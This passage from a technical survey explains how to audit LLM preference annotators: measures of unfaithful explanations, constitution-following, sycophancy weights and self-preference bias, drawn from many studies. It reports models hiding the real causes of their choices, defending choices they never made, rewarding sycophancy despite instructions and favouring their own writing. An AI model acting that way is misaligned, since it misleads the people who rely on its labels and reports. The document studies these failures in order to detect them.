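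### Asking the annotator for its reasons

Asking an annotator why it chose a response can miss something that affected the choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added false labels about the age or source of responses, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between them and explain why. On a set of 100 explanatory questions, GPT-4o picked the first response 72% of the time when it was labeled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. When the researchers swapped the labels, it picked the same responses 42% of the time. Across all the tests, neither model mentioned the labels in its explanations, and both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

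An annotator can also defend a choice it never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose one response from each of 200 pairs, then calmly told them they had picked the other response and asked for reasons. In one pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive," then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" when told it had chosen that response.

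Most models did much better than this example suggests. Nine of the 15 accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In a similar experiment, the 50 human participants failed to report 91% of the swaps. Wu also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, leaving only their choice. Acceptance rose to over 50% with DeepSeek-R1, which is the surge the abstract describes, but the increase was statistically significant in only four models. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

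A model can catch the false statement by rereading the conversation, so catching it doesn't show that the model's original reasons were right. The experiment does show that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. The wording of a follow-up question also affects the answer. When the user correctly described the model's choice but argued for the other response, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

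Asking annotators for evidence before they choose may help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of equivalent summaries with misleading labels about who wrote them, then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely reduced this. But when they first had to write notes with supporting quotations and score the summaries from those notes alone, they changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals. The procedure also changes how the annotator chooses, so it can't reveal the reasons behind existing labels.

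An annotator's scores on separate criteria may also fail to explain its overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models score responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict in the same answer. They then used a regression to predict the verdict from the five scores, and another that included squares and products of the scores.

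The criteria left 26.2% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 70.8% unexplained with reasoning and up to 90.5% without it. Some of the unexplained variation is random noise rather than the effect of hidden priorities. Even a good fit wouldn't show that the criteria determined the verdicts, because the overall preference may have influenced the scores on each criterion. Consistent with this possibility, ranking models by different criteria gave nearly the same order in most cases, with correlations above 0.93.

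There is also evidence that models can report some of their priorities. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 fictional people choosing between products such as apartments or refrigerators. Each person had random weights for five attributes, and the training examples contained only their choices. The researchers used regressions to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models in separate conversations to report them. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this training, the models could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

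Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for people whose weights had not appeared in that training. It also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had. But these were choices between products with five listed attributes, and judging two long responses is much less structured. Even in this simple setting, a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights.

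Stated reasons are therefore most useful as a source of candidate attributes. If an annotator says it values cultural sensitivity and the attribute list doesn't include it, the auditor can add it and test it on held-out labels. If the added attribute predicts none of the choices, even in pairs where the responses clearly differ in cultural sensitivity, the annotator's statement is not a good reason to keep it.

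## Comparing the recovered priorities with the annotator's instructions

An auditor who has recovered an annotator's principles and priority weights can compare them with the constitution in its prompt. A mismatch doesn't always mean the annotator failed to follow its instructions. Suppose the constitution lists accuracy and reassurance as goals without ranking them. An annotator that usually favors accuracy has made a choice the constitution left open, while one that picks a response worse on both counts has departed from it. Buyl and colleagues give definitions that distinguish these cases.

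### Consensus, conflict and indifference

The auditor first determines which response each principle favors, if any, then sorts the pairs into three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors a response, and no principle favors the other one.
- Conflict: at least two principles favor different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favors either response.

Only the consensus pairs have a right answer under the constitution. Buyl and colleagues call a choice against the consensus arbitrary, and measure

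arbitrariness = choices against the consensus / all choices on consensus pairs.

On conflict pairs, they measure how often one principle, c, wins against another, d:

supremacy of c over d = choices that side with c / all choices where c and d disagree.

Both measures leave out pairs on which the annotator declines to choose. To turn the supremacies into one priority score per principle, Buyl and colleagues treat principles like chess players and conflicts like games. The predicted chance that the annotator sides with c over d is σ(w_c − w_d), which is the Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of responses. The fitted scores maximize

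Σ f_cd × [S_cd log σ(w_c − w_d) + (1 − S_cd) log σ(w_d − w_c)],

where S_cd is the supremacy of c over d, f_cd is how often they conflict, and the sum runs over all pairs of principles. The last measure compares the rankings of two annotators:

discrepancy = pairs of principles in opposite order / all pairs of principles.

Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings give 100%, and unrelated rankings give 50% on average.

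The following example applies the three principles from the health example to 1,000 invented pairs.

| Accuracy favors | Referral favors | Reassurance favors | Group | Pairs | Annotator picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | A | Neither | Consensus | 300 | 270 |
| A | B | Neither | Conflict | 80 | 60 |
| Neither | A | B | Conflict | 80 | 60 |
| A | Neither | B | Conflict | 40 | 36 |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference | 500 | 260 |

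The annotator chose against the consensus 30 times out of 300, so its arbitrariness is 10%. Accuracy beats referral 75% of the time, referral beats reassurance 75% of the time, and accuracy beats reassurance 90% of the time. Priority scores of 1.10 for accuracy, 0 for referral and −1.10 for reassurance reproduce all three figures. A second annotator that ranked referral first, accuracy second and reassurance third would order one of the three pairs of principles differently, so the discrepancy would be 33%.

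Real conflicts often involve more than two principles, and supremacy counts a win for every principle on the winning side. When some principles usually agree, a joint regression on all their votes separates them better than supremacy does. Arbitrariness also includes random error, so the auditor should compare it with how often the annotator changes its label when shown the same comparison again.

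### What the measures showed for people and models

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to two safety datasets, using 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the researchers borrowed 21 from *Collective Constitutional AI*, an earlier project that surveyed members of the public on what rules an AI should follow. They used GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favored, showed it the responses in both orders, and discarded the few votes that changed.

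The principles conflicted on only 15% to 20% of pairs. The table gives each annotator's arbitrariness and the discrepancy between its ranking of the principles and the human annotators' ranking.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
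| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

On HH-RLHF, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm. The three models mostly ranked supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest. GPT-4o's discrepancy of 35.1% means it ordered about 74 of the 210 pairs of principles differently from people. The standard errors on HH-RLHF are five to seven points, so the gap between GPT-4o and Claude is not meaningful.

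DeepSeek-V3 gave more priority to helpfulness than the other two models did. In one conversation, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé. DeepSeek preferred a response that offered to help fix the résumé, which better fit the principle of being helpful. Claude and the human annotator preferred one that asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things listed on it.

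None of these annotators saw the 21 principles. The models were asked only which response was better, so their arbitrariness reflects how well their own judgment happened to match the list. An auditor can find out what a constitution changes by having the annotator label the same pairs with and without it and comparing the two sets of measures.

The share of conflicts also depends on how the auditor collects the principles' votes. Buyl and colleagues let GPT-4o abstain when neither response clearly followed a principle better. Clifford and colleagues told their models to "be decisive" and to abstain only if a principle truly could not apply. A prompt like theirs would produce more votes on the same pairs, and therefore probably more conflicts and fewer cases of indifference.

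### GPT-4o's double role

GPT-4o's arbitrariness of 0.65% is weak evidence of how well it follows principles, because GPT-4o also decided which response each principle favored. Buyl and colleagues attribute the low figure to this. If GPT-4o overlooks a conspiracy theory in a response, the mistake can affect both its reading of the principle and its overall choice, so the two still agree. Claude's 9.3%, by contrast, includes pairs on which Claude simply read a principle differently from GPT-4o.

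This effect can be large in human ratings. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used pairs from MultiPref, where raters scored the responses on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. They selected pairs with a consensus, meaning that one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Raters' overall preferences went against the consensus in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it was based on their own criterion scores. The figure rose to 28.8% when the consensus was based on the average of other raters' scores. The overall preferences were the same in both calculations, so the source of the criterion scores explains the whole difference. Using a single other rater's scores also produced a gap of about 29 percentage points, so averaging wasn't the cause.

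These figures nearly match those for GPT-4o and people on HH-RLHF. The match is a coincidence, since the data and criteria differ, but in both studies a rater can look almost perfectly principled by their own reading of the criteria and quite arbitrary by someone else's. Much of the 28.9% for people may therefore reflect disagreement with GPT-4o about which response a principle favors. The models also had an advantage over people because they could decline to choose when neither response was clearly better, and the measure drops those pairs, whereas every human label favors one response.

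An auditor can test for the effect by having several models apply the principles and recalculating arbitrariness from each model's votes. If GPT-4o's arbitrariness rises to about 9% when Claude applies the principles, and Claude's falls close to zero, the original difference came from GPT-4o both labeling the preferences and applying the principles.

### Applying a rule and reading the responses

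Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2024. Pan and colleagues ran newer tests that separate an annotator's ability to read the responses correctly from its ability to apply the rule to what it has read. Their benchmark, TradeoffBench, uses simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, and five pass-or-fail criteria, including correctness, completeness and concision. In one condition, they gave six open-weight models a list of which response did better on each criterion, without the responses themselves. They told the models to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to mark conflicts as underdetermined.

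Given the list, all six models judged all 2,566 consensus pairs correctly. When they read the responses themselves, they judged only 44.6% to 75.3% correctly, though errors included marking a tie as well as picking the wrong winner. Choices against a consensus may therefore come more often from misreading the responses than from disregarding the principles.

Even with the list, the models picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, against their instructions. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses and found 577 cases in which a model picked the same response both times. In all 577, the model chose the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned majority voting.

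Auditors can check whether a simple count of principles predicts an annotator's choices in conflicts as well as the fitted priorities do. If it does, the annotator may be choosing by how many principles support each response. A concern that the constitution repeats in three overlapping principles would then count three times, whether or not the constitution's writers meant to give it more importance.

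The six models ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a similar test with three reasoning models, only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts broke the rule. Violations were more common on real text. Among MultiPref pairs where four raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 despite a rule against it, and one open-weight reasoning model did so in 25 of 29. When the instructions included no guidance on resolving conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol did not state the trade-off behind its choice in 29.8% of 400 cases.

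Preference labeling normally forces a choice, so the labels can't show whether the annotator noticed a conflict. For a sample of pairs where the principles conflict, an auditor who can still query the annotator could offer a third answer, "the principles don't determine a choice".

### Weights from models told to follow Claude's constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, fitted weights to the choices of models that had been given a constitution. They used Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long prose document, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into a measurable rubric of 329 items. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition of one behavior, a numbered scale and notes for the grader. About 60% of the items concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

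The researchers revised the items so that a higher score always meant more of one behavior. For example, feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so they scored harshness and softness separately. They also replaced an item on political balance with two items, one measuring how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and the other how fully it develops right-leaning ones. A single scale would have given the same score to a response that argued both sides well and one that argued neither.

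The study covered four topics: political questions, harmful requests, feedback on a user's work, and recommendations that might reflect gender bias. Most items rarely came up in these topics. Gaebler and colleagues kept 89 items, mainly those whose scores varied enough to be informative. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether the models followed the other 240.

Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of responses on the 89 items. Each model also ranked the responses with the full constitution in its prompt. It picked the best response, the researchers removed that one, and it picked again from the rest until it had ranked them all. This produced about 800 rankings per model. The fitted reward of a response is a weighted sum of its scores,

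r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

and the probability of picking response A from those that remain is

exp r(A) / (sum of exp r over the remaining responses).

When only two responses are left, this model reduces to Bradley-Terry, so its weights can be interpreted like the priority weights fitted to pairs. Their signs are a direct test of compliance with the constitution. Following a constitution may require trading one good quality for another, but if the constitution discourages a behavior, more of that behavior should not make a response more attractive, all else equal.

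The clearest failure to follow the constitution was on sycophancy, which it explicitly discourages. Only GPT-OSS followed this instruction, with a negative weight on sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma.

Praise alone doesn't prove sycophancy, since the work may deserve it. Gaebler and colleagues therefore removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated a new response, and had the grader judge how far the original response had shifted from the new one toward what the user wanted to hear. They scored shifts away from the user's wishes separately, so that overcorrection would also count as a fault.

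The design also makes it less likely that Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy comes from a general preference for generous ratings. Each poem or mathematical solution appeared twice, once with a user who liked it and once with a user who disliked it, and the candidate responses covered every rating from 1 to 5. A preference for generous ratings would favor responses that agree with the first user and disagree with the second, so it shouldn't produce a positive weight on sycophancy by itself. The weight could still reflect correlation with other items, because 89 weights is a lot to estimate from 800 rankings.

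All three models are small, and the constitution was written for a different model, so these results don't show how Claude would rank the same responses. But they show that an annotator may not apply a rule against sycophancy even when the rule is in its prompt. Because the weight is explicit, a developer can change it before training.

### When one model both scores and ranks

Each model in the study by Gaebler and colleagues both scored and ranked the same responses, as GPT-4o did. If a model's overall preferences influence its scores, as they may have in *JudgeProfile*, the fitted weights will make its rankings look more faithful to the constitution than they are.

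For sycophancy, such a bias would push the weight down, because the model would score the responses it preferred as less sycophantic. The bias can't easily explain Gemma's positive weight, but it could account for part of GPT-OSS's negative one. Qwen's result is harder to interpret, because random scoring errors pull a weight toward zero. Sycophancy may have had little effect on Qwen's choices, or Qwen may have been poor at detecting it.

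An auditor can distinguish these possibilities by having another model score the same responses, checking a sample by hand, and refitting the weights. If Qwen's weight on sycophancy becomes clearly negative with more accurate scores, its rankings penalized sycophancy but its own scores were too noisy to show it. The original scores are still worth keeping because they indicate what the annotator could recognize.

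Numbered scales can add errors of their own. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels without changing what each level meant, then converted the scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never matched the originals better than scores from a repeat run with the original numbering did, and the paper concludes that the numbering affected every judge to some degree. Larger models were not necessarily less affected, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more affected than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks. Scoring a sample of items with the scale in both directions would show how much the numbering matters in a given audit.

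### Whether annotators apply the definitions they are given

A constitution may instruct an annotator to avoid toxic responses and include a definition of toxicity. That definition may differ from the one the annotator learned in training. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested which of the two determines the labels. They gave nine models messages from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful content. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their summary for general readers, gives the example of "you are awful at this," which might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group.

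Adding the correct definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all prompts that added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of their original errors. They corrected 20.8% of the errors they had made with more than 90% reported confidence. In some of these cases the human label may be wrong, so a perfect annotator wouldn't change every answer counted as an error.

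The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. When Casanova and colleagues substituted a definition from another dataset, narrow definitions of hate speech made the models label too few messages as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and a broad definition from gaming made them label too many, by 13 points. One wrong definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones (82.6%). Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so an annotator's confidence can't be used to detect when it is applying the wrong standard.

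The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with more similar explanations tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62). An auditor can run this check with a few prompts before any labeling. But the correlation is modest, and the study doesn't show that a closer match causes better labels.

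The study used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, and they labeled single messages rather than pairs. Swapping definitions would also work for pairs. The auditor picks pairs in which two definitions favor different responses, and has the annotator label them once under each definition. If the preferred response rarely changes, the annotator is relying on its own definition of the concept. The auditor also needs control pairs on which both definitions agree, because an annotator that switches labels easily will change correct ones too. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, corrected 73.7% of its errors under one substituted definition but also made 21.0% of its correct answers wrong.

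### When the instructions are unclear

Sometimes the annotator and the auditor have different but reasonable interpretations of the same principle. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and had them judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from interpreting the text differently.

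When judges disagree that much, the method of combining their verdicts can change the conclusion. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, a majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers 9.7% of the time. When an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%. An audit with a single judge could report very different violation rates depending on which model was used as the judge.

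He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare this problem to interpreting laws. A rule to minimize harm, for instance, could cover only physical harm or also damage to someone's feelings or reputation. They tried two remedies from legal practice: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling models which method of interpretation to use. On 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations, each remedy made a panel of models significantly more consistent in judging whether a response followed the rules.

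The same kind of panel can help an auditor decide which departures to count. Several models apply each principle to a sample of pairs, and the auditor reads the pairs they disagree on. If the principle's wording supports both readings, the auditor reports that it needs rewriting. If the panel and a human reader agree on what the principle requires and the annotator still regularly chooses the other response, the auditor can report that the annotator didn't follow it.

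## Measuring whether an annotator favours its own writing

An annotator sometimes compares its own response with another model's, as when a developer uses one model both to write responses and to label them, or when the policy labels its own outputs. The annotator may also be related to a response's author, for example if one was trained on the other's text. Self-preference is an annotator's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality warrants. If it affects the labels, training will reward the policy for resembling the annotator, and an audit may mistake the effect for a priority such as clarity or structure.

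### Why the raw rate misleads

An annotator that usually chooses its own response isn't necessarily biased, because its responses may be better. Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs, each containing one response it wrote and one from another model. An unrelated annotator labels the same pairs, and independent grading shows which response in each pair is better.

| Author of the better response | Pairs | Annotator picks its own | Unrelated annotator picks that same response |
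|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The annotator | 580 | 530 | 522 |
| The other model | 420 | 120 | 105 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 650 | 627 |

The annotator picks its own response 65% of the time. It would have done so 58% of the time if it had always chosen the better response, so quality explains most of the 65%. Its mistakes are more informative than this overall rate. It picks its own response in 120 of the 420 pairs where that response is worse (28.6%) and rejects it in 50 of the 580 pairs where it is better (8.6%), a gap of 20 percentage points.

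Only five points of this gap could come from the annotator under audit judging its own work. The unrelated annotator wrote neither response, yet it makes the same two mistakes 25.0% and 10.0% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Perhaps the annotator under audit writes longer responses, and both annotators prefer longer ones.

On the 420 pairs where the other model's response was better, the annotators' error rates differ by 3.6 points, and a sample of this size may not be enough to confirm such a small difference. If 40 errors are unique to the annotator under audit and 25 to the unrelated one, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to seven points. Using several unrelated annotators reduces the risk that one annotator's unusual tastes distort the comparison.

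*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, applies the same idea to rankings. Its main measure is

D = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer.

If the other judges rank an answer third on average and its author ranks it second, D is 1. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

The choice of comparison can change which models look biased. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared the families' responses to 194 prompts. The responses from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge saw its own writing. The researchers first measured how much more each judge supported its own family than the other families. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi unbiased (−0.4), but the measure mostly reflected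 the quality of each family's responses (correlation 0.95).

They then measured how much more support each family got from its own judge than from the other three judges. Qwen and Yi now had the same bias, 7.6 points. The Yi judge supported Yi's responses only 49.7% of the time, but the other judges supported them even less often, at 42.1%. The bias was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

### Do stronger models favor themselves more?

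Two studies from 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether stronger models are more biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions, whose answers can be checked. Eleven open models compared their own responses with those of seven other models. The study measured harmful self-preference as how often an annotator chose its own response when only the other model's was correct. In the example above, this figure is 28.6%.

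The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, was usually right when it chose its own response. On mathematics problems where only one response was correct, the responses of its own that it chose were correct about 97% of the time. But when its own response was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer mistakes but favor their own answers more often when they do make one.

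Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, found less bias in larger models. They used open-ended requests, translation and questions about common misconceptions, and took the majority view of three other models as the reference. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = annotator's rate of choosing itself − reference judges' rate of choosing it.

In the example above, the DBG score is 65% − 58% = 7 points. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own responses 52.3% of the time, while the reference judges chose them 54.5% of the time, so the model slightly undervalued its own responses. When Qwen models of different sizes judged themselves against Llama-3.1-70B, the DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The reference judges matched human judgments on only 74 of 100 pairs.

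Random guessing could explain the smallest model's score. A judge that picks at random chooses its own response half the time. If its responses deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score will be 42 points even though it doesn't favour its own writing. The harmful self-preference measure has a similar problem. A model that arrives at the wrong answer 54 will probably prefer any response that gives 54, whoever wrote it.

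Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a control for both problems. They took pairs in which the annotator's response was worse than a reference response, then replaced the annotator's response with another model's that was also worse than the reference. The measure is

excess = P(annotator picks its own worse response) − P(annotator picks another model's worse response).

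A judge that guesses will treat both responses alike, so its excess will be about zero. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval:

| Parameters | Picks its own worse response | Excess (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

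The table explains much of the disagreement. The smallest models often chose their own worse responses because they couldn't tell which response was better. The larger models did so less often, but they were more likely to choose a worse response when it was their own than when it wasn't. An auditor who looked only at the middle column would therefore worry about the wrong models.

Across the reruns, which covered 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This average counts any fall below zero as a reduction of more than 100%, so it is high even though some large effects remain. On general knowledge questions, for example, Llama-3.3-70B still chose its own wrong answers 23.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

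The control is imperfect because two responses can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Using only control responses with the same wrong answer as the annotator's gave consistent but noisier results, so shared mistakes probably don't explain the remaining bias. Subtracting the control could also hide part of the bias if the control response comes from the annotator's own model family, because the annotator may favor that response too.

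### Comparing responses of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to use only pairs of about equally good responses. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' responses to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale. They treated two responses as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own responses with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model chose its own response in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated response in both orders when other models had written the pair.

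Self-preference ranged from +30.7 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to reject its own responses. Seven models identified the better response in fewer than 80% of pairs with a large gap in quality. Of the 13 that reached 80%, six favored their own responses by more than eight points, four favored other models' responses by more than eight, and three were close to neutral.

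These figures may still include preferences unrelated to authorship. Yang and colleagues say their baseline removes general tastes such as a liking for length, but its definition doesn't support this. Each response in a baseline pair takes a turn as the designated one, so the baseline is half the rate at which the annotator picks the same response in both orders. For LongCat, it was 43.4%. If most annotators like LongCat's style, LongCat could choose its own responses much more often than that without any self-preference. Having other annotators judge the same pairs would show how much of the result is specific to LongCat.

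The paired responses may also differ more in quality than their scores suggest. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same response differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin for calling two responses equal. Three human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications on a set of cases chosen to be close.

### What might cause self-preference

One explanation for self-preference is that annotators recognize their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples, after which both identified their own writing more than 90% of the time. Versions of the models that were better at recognizing their own writing also tended to favor it more. This suggested that recognition causes the bias, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summarization tests with their control,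 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose their own worse summaries about 18 to 23 points less often than other models' worse summaries.

An annotator may also favour its own writing because the wording is familiar. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that annotators favour text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words they can easily predict (recounted in Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, but text from other sources can too. An annotator could therefore favour its own writing without recognising it.

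The study of model families supports this explanation. On average, judges gave each word fragment in their own family's responses about twice the probability they gave fragments in other families' responses. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to a regression, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%, though this is only a correlation.

Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference without using any text the models had written. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then scored the selections on a seven-point scale without seeing who had made them. The models' habits were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified the source of a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality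 of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This is consistent with self-preference depending on wording or style, though choosing story elements is very different from writing a response.

The models scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten models showed this effect, and it was about the same whether the label was true or false. An auditor should therefore check that the annotation prompt doesn't reveal who wrote each response, and that the responses don't name their author.

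Style may also matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same lively style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Rewriting changes wording as well as style, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Changing the annotator's activations

Researchers can look for a cause of self-preference inside a model by editing its activations, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did for length bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three other models judged by majority which summary was better. The researchers took the difference between Llama's average activations on biased choices and on unbiased ones. They added this difference, called a steering vector, to the activations as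 the model made new choices. They trained a second vector directly to make the model choose GPT-3.5's summary in biased cases. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama with DPO, the training method described in the first section.

The table shows how often each method reversed Llama's original choice, for vectors built from prompts that hid the authors:

| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's summary |
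|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vector from averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The vectors reversed nearly all of the biased choices, as the abstract emphasizes. But the vector from averages also reversed 87% of the choices in which Llama's own summary was better, so it pushed the model away from its own writing regardless of quality. DPO corrected only half of the biased choices but reversed far fewer of the good ones.

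The experiment gives causal evidence that these activations influence whether the model chooses its own summary. It doesn't show whether they represent bias separately from quality, or whether the model recognises its own writing or responds to familiar wording or style. It also covers only one small model and one task.

### Preference leakage

An annotator can also favor a model that learned from its text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study what happens when the model that generates training data is related to the model that later judges the result. They define three kinds of relation:

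- **Same model:** one model both generates the training data and judges the student trained on it.
- **Inheritance:** the generator or the judge is a fine-tuned version of the other, or learned from the other's outputs.
- **Same family:** the generator and the judge are different versions or sizes from one line of models, such as GPT.

To measure leakage, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. For a student S, the excess support from its related judge is

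excess(S) = (win rate from the related judge − average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average is over the two judges being compared. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time with its related judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. Both judges see the same responses, so differences in quality largely cancel out.

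The size of the effect depended on the models. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, which corresponds to win rates of about 62% and 38% in an even contest. It was 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger student, Qwen2.5-14B.

Closer relations generally produced more leakage. These scores come from experiments with Mistral-7B students, averaged over two benchmarks:

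| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---:|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges favoured their own students' responses even though, when asked to identify them, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small text classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote a response 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up detectable features from their training data. Rewriting the responses to remove distinctive style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting cut it to 9.8%, and changing the wording to 11.2%.

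Preference labels leaked much less than written responses. The score was 5.2% when the generators only chose between two responses and the student learned from those choices through DPO, compared with 23.6% when the student was fine-tuned on the generators' own answers. But models often provide both in practice. A developer may fine-tune a policy on GPT-4o's answers, then have GPT-4o label preferences between the policy's responses and those of other models. GPT-4o would then be judging its own student, even though it wrote none of the responses.

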